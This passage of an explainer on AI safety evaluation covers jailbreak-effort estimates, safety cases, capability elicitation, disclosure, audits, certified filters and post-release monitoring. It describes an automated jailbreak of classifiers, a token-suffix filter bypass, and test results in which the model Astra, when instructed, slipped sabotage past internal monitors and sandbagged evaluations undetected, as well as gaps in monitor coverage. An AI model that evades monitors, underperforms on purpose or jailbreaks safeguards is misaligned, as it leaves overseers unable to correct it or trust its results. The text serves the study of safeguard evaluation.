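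Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, so the zeros show resistance only to fixed combinations of these techniques. They present the test as a minimum standard that an insecure system could still pass. Failing the test is much more informative than passing it, because other companies already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks.

### Why effort is not the same as safety

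A high cost makes a system safer only if it stops the people who would do harm. The number of attackers matters as well as the cost to each. Suppose an expert needs 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with the same chance in every hour. If attackers spend H hours between them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − e^(−H/1,000).

If 200 attackers spend ten hours each, and each has a 1% chance of success, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. This assumes that they are all as skilled as the expert and don't duplicate each other's work, so the true chance is probably lower. But one success is enough if that attacker posts the method online, since the others can copy it in minutes.

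Automation can also make a figure for hours of effort irrelevant. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's team sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had refused a dangerous request, until it complied. The institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took months to invent and cost about $330 in queries, but anyone with a working copy can skip the months of development. An effort figure therefore needs a date and a list of the methods the testers tried.

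Some of the institute's advantages bias its figures the other way. OpenAI has given its testers prototypes of safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave government testers direct access to classifier scores. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer without this help. AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer than seven hours to develop its attack. Nobody seems to have measured how much longer, so we can't convert an expert's hours into a novice's.

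Attackers can also choose which system to attack. An attacker who would accept help from any of the four models that Timm and colleagues tested needs to spend only about $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI invest in their safeguards. Attackers can avoid most safeguards by using a model with public or stolen weights.

Strong safeguards can still be worthwhile if the best-defended model is also the most capable one. AISI expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so some model with weak safeguards will eventually have that ability too. Safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give people time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws. The evidence on effort supports a claim of delay much better than a claim that the harm won't happen.

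### A safety case built on effort

A developer who uses the effort spent searching for failures to argue that a system is "safe enough" has to state the steps in between. A safety case supports each step with evidence or an explicit assumption. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) works through an example for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause serious harm.

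The developer first has a red team try to get harmful help from the assistant, to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. It then puts the estimate into an *uplift model*, which calculates how much the assistant adds to the harm that people would cause anyway. If the result is below the level it has set as acceptable, the developer can release the assistant. After release, it updates the estimate as new attacks appear and responds if the risk rises too far.

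To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain serious crime. Without AI, 0.2% of them succeed, and with unrestricted help from the assistant, 1% would. Releasing the assistant without safeguards would therefore lead to 8 extra successful crimes a year, raising the total from 2 to 10.

Now suppose the red team needs 50 hours to evade the safeguards, and the developer estimates that 90% of would-be criminals would give up on evading them and carry on without AI. Only 100 people then get the assistant's help, which leads to 0.8 extra crimes a year. If the developer's limit is one extra crime a year, the assistant passes.

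Then somebody publishes a method that takes an hour, and only 20% of would-be criminals give up. The number of extra crimes rises to 6.4, and the argument fails even though the assistant hasn't changed. The institute's example therefore continues after release, when the developer needs to learn about the new method quickly and have a response ready, such as restricting access until it can block the method.

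The safety case turns an effort claim into an absolute one, but the red team supplies only one of the numbers this requires. The others are how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much the assistant would help them. If there are 2,000 would-be criminals instead of 1,000, the assistant causes 1.6 extra crimes a year and fails, even if no one finds a new attack. No test of the assistant's replies can show how many people want to commit the crime, but writing the argument down lets a critic see the number and dispute it.

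The amount of help is also uncertain. AISI warns that compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. A jailbreak that gets the assistant to answer every request might therefore add less harm than the calculation assumes.

### Can a test show that a model lacks an ability?

A developer wouldn't need strong safeguards if its model couldn't give dangerous help even without them. Many safety cases have relied on this argument. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two premises behind such cases. One is that a model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that weaker versions of the ability will appear in tests before the dangerous one does.

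If a model completes a task, we know that it can do at least that much. If it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, so tests give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. In one benchmark of a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on one attempt and 100% with several.

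Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that warning signs will appear early enough. A developer may test too rarely to see the weaker ability before the dangerous one develops, or a single improvement could produce both at once.

They accept that tests can assess misuse in principle, because only the abilities that human attackers can draw out matter. The testers then have to be better than the attackers at drawing out those abilities. Developers can give testers advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but anyone who steals the model's weights gets the same advantages. Testers can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a government's specialists. If a model pursues harmful aims of its own, even excellent testers might not be enough, because the model may use its abilities better than they can.

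Barnett and Thiergart argue convincingly that a failed search for an ability does not prove its absence, but they go too far in saying that it is not strong evidence on its own. It can be good evidence if the team usually finds the ability in models known to have it. The dispute is about whether a team's record on known models carries over to a more capable one. Barnett and Thiergart have good reason to doubt this, especially for abilities beyond those of any human, because nobody can build a reference model that has them.

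Developers of the strongest models are losing the ability to argue that their models are incapable of serious harm. OpenAI classes Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. To argue that Astra is safe, OpenAI therefore has to rely on the model's behaviour and safeguards.

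### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check these arguments only if developers publish enough detail. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to tell how far the trials depended on each other.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, to be completed for each model and each kind of harm. The main ones are:

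- the threat model and the method used to look for failures
- what counts as one trial (a prompt or a whole campaign), how many trials there were and how many failed
- how many replies the testers collected per prompt, and how closely related the prompts were
- an upper bound on the harm rate
- how often the same method finds the harm in a model known to be unacceptable, and how often in an acceptable one
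- how much worse the model does on reworded prompts and on new kinds of attack
- the strongest claim that the result supports

Reporting most of this would take developers little extra work, because they already have the data when they run the test. The exception is the detection rates, which matter most for an adaptive campaign but can only be measured by running the search on other models. For the four firms that tested Astra, we can report four campaigns and no qualifying jailbreaks, but we don't know how often the same firms would have broken a system with a serious weakness.

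The template is designed for results with no failures and has no fields for hours or money. A claim about effort would need more fields, such as who attacked the system, what access they had, how long they spent, when they stopped and how long the quickest success took. Kaur also recommends that developers register their criteria before testing. Otherwise a developer can decide how much effort would have been enough after seeing the result.

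### How tests affect decisions now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic can test the relative claim that the filters have improved by running the same attacks on the old and new versions. To justify the absolute claim that they have improved enough, it would also need to estimate what attackers will do, as in the safety case.

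Developers have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

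Better access mainly helps with existence claims, because evaluators who can see internal records may find failures that an outside test would miss. It could also make effort claims more trustworthy if evaluators can check how long a search took and which successes the developer left out. It doesn't remove the limits on absolute claims, because even the developer's own employees can't try every prompt.

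Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline. An auditor can confirm that a company carried out the tests it described and followed its own rules. This confirmation supports a claim about the company's conduct, but it supports a claim about the model's safety only if the tests and rules are good enough.

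The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about testing. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate their most capable models for severe risks and to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A judgement that it is acceptable is an absolute claim. Signatories also agree that their testers will try to match the skill of realistic attackers in drawing out dangerous behaviour, so the quality of the search becomes part of the evidence. They must normally use independent evaluators too, except for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. That exception rests on a relative claim, so any mistake in the earlier model's assessment carries over to the new one.

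The British institute has no regulatory power, according to The Star, so companies choose whether to act on the failures it finds. Its results are mostly existence and effort claims, which can help a company repair its safeguards but don't determine whether the company should release a model.

### Mathematical certificates

A developer can prove some narrow claims instead of testing them. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a method that protects a filter against attacks that add text to a harmful request.

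Suppose the theatre's filter blocks the question "Who is the murderer?", but an attacker gets it past the filter by adding 20 nonsense tokens to the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, and so on until it has removed 20 tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original question, which the filter blocks, so no ending of up to 20 tokens can work. If the filter catches 90% of a set of harmful requests, erase-and-check will catch at least 90% of them with any such ending added, including endings that nobody has thought of.

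This claim covers every prompt in an astronomically large set and doesn't depend on sampling them. But it applies only to inserted tokens. A rewritten question, such as one turned into a poem, is outside the certificate because removing tokens doesn't turn it back into the plain request. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the system also has to check every way of removing them. For a 100-token prompt, there are 161,700 ways to remove three tokens and about 17 trillion ways to remove ten.

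The extra checks also increase false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on the 21 versions are independent, it will block 19% of harmless prompts. The increase should be smaller in practice, because the versions are so similar that the errors will be related.

### Systems without dangerous permissions

A developer can also make some failures impossible by limiting what the system can reach. If the theatre never gives the chatbot the last act of a new, unpublished play, no jailbreak can make it reveal the murderer, except by a lucky guess. An agent without access to a payment system can't be talked into sending money. These claims are absolute and hold however skilled the attacker is.

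But they hold only if the restriction works. In the four Anthropic incidents, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. Developers still have to test the restriction, though this is usually easier than testing a model, because engineers can inspect the permissions and ordinary code enforces them.

Restrictions also don't remove what a model already knows. The theatre can't keep the ending of a famous mystery from a chatbot that read it during training. Many permissions are useful and dangerous for the same reason. Under its ordinary safeguards, Astra completes only 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which security teams use to check whether a flaw is real. For vetted users of a programme called Daybreak Blue, it completes 92%. The safety of this wider access therefore depends partly on who gets it, and OpenAI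 lists compromised accounts of trusted users among the threats.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can find failures that no tester thought of, and it measures failures in real use. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works, and can pause or end a conversation. Other monitors look for misuse, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly try to get dangerous help.

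A monitor can miss failures, so the number it detects is only a lower bound on the number that occur. Its coverage may also have gaps. OpenAI doesn't apply its misalignment monitor in one of its programming interfaces, and some requests in another lack the identifiers needed to connect the steps of a long task. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors and could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. Because Astra was following instructions, these results don't show that it evades monitoring in ordinary use.

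Developers also have to test their monitors, which raises many of the same problems. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (November 2026), UK AISI reports a case study in which one component of the evaluation could undermine claims that a monitor was reliable.

Even a monitor that misses nothing can act too late. OpenAI's misalignment monitor runs while the agent works, so a harmful action can take place before the monitor stops it. Some actions, such as cancelling an order, can be reversed, but revealing information can't. The theatre's monitor can close the chat after the chatbot names the murderer, but the customer already knows the ending.
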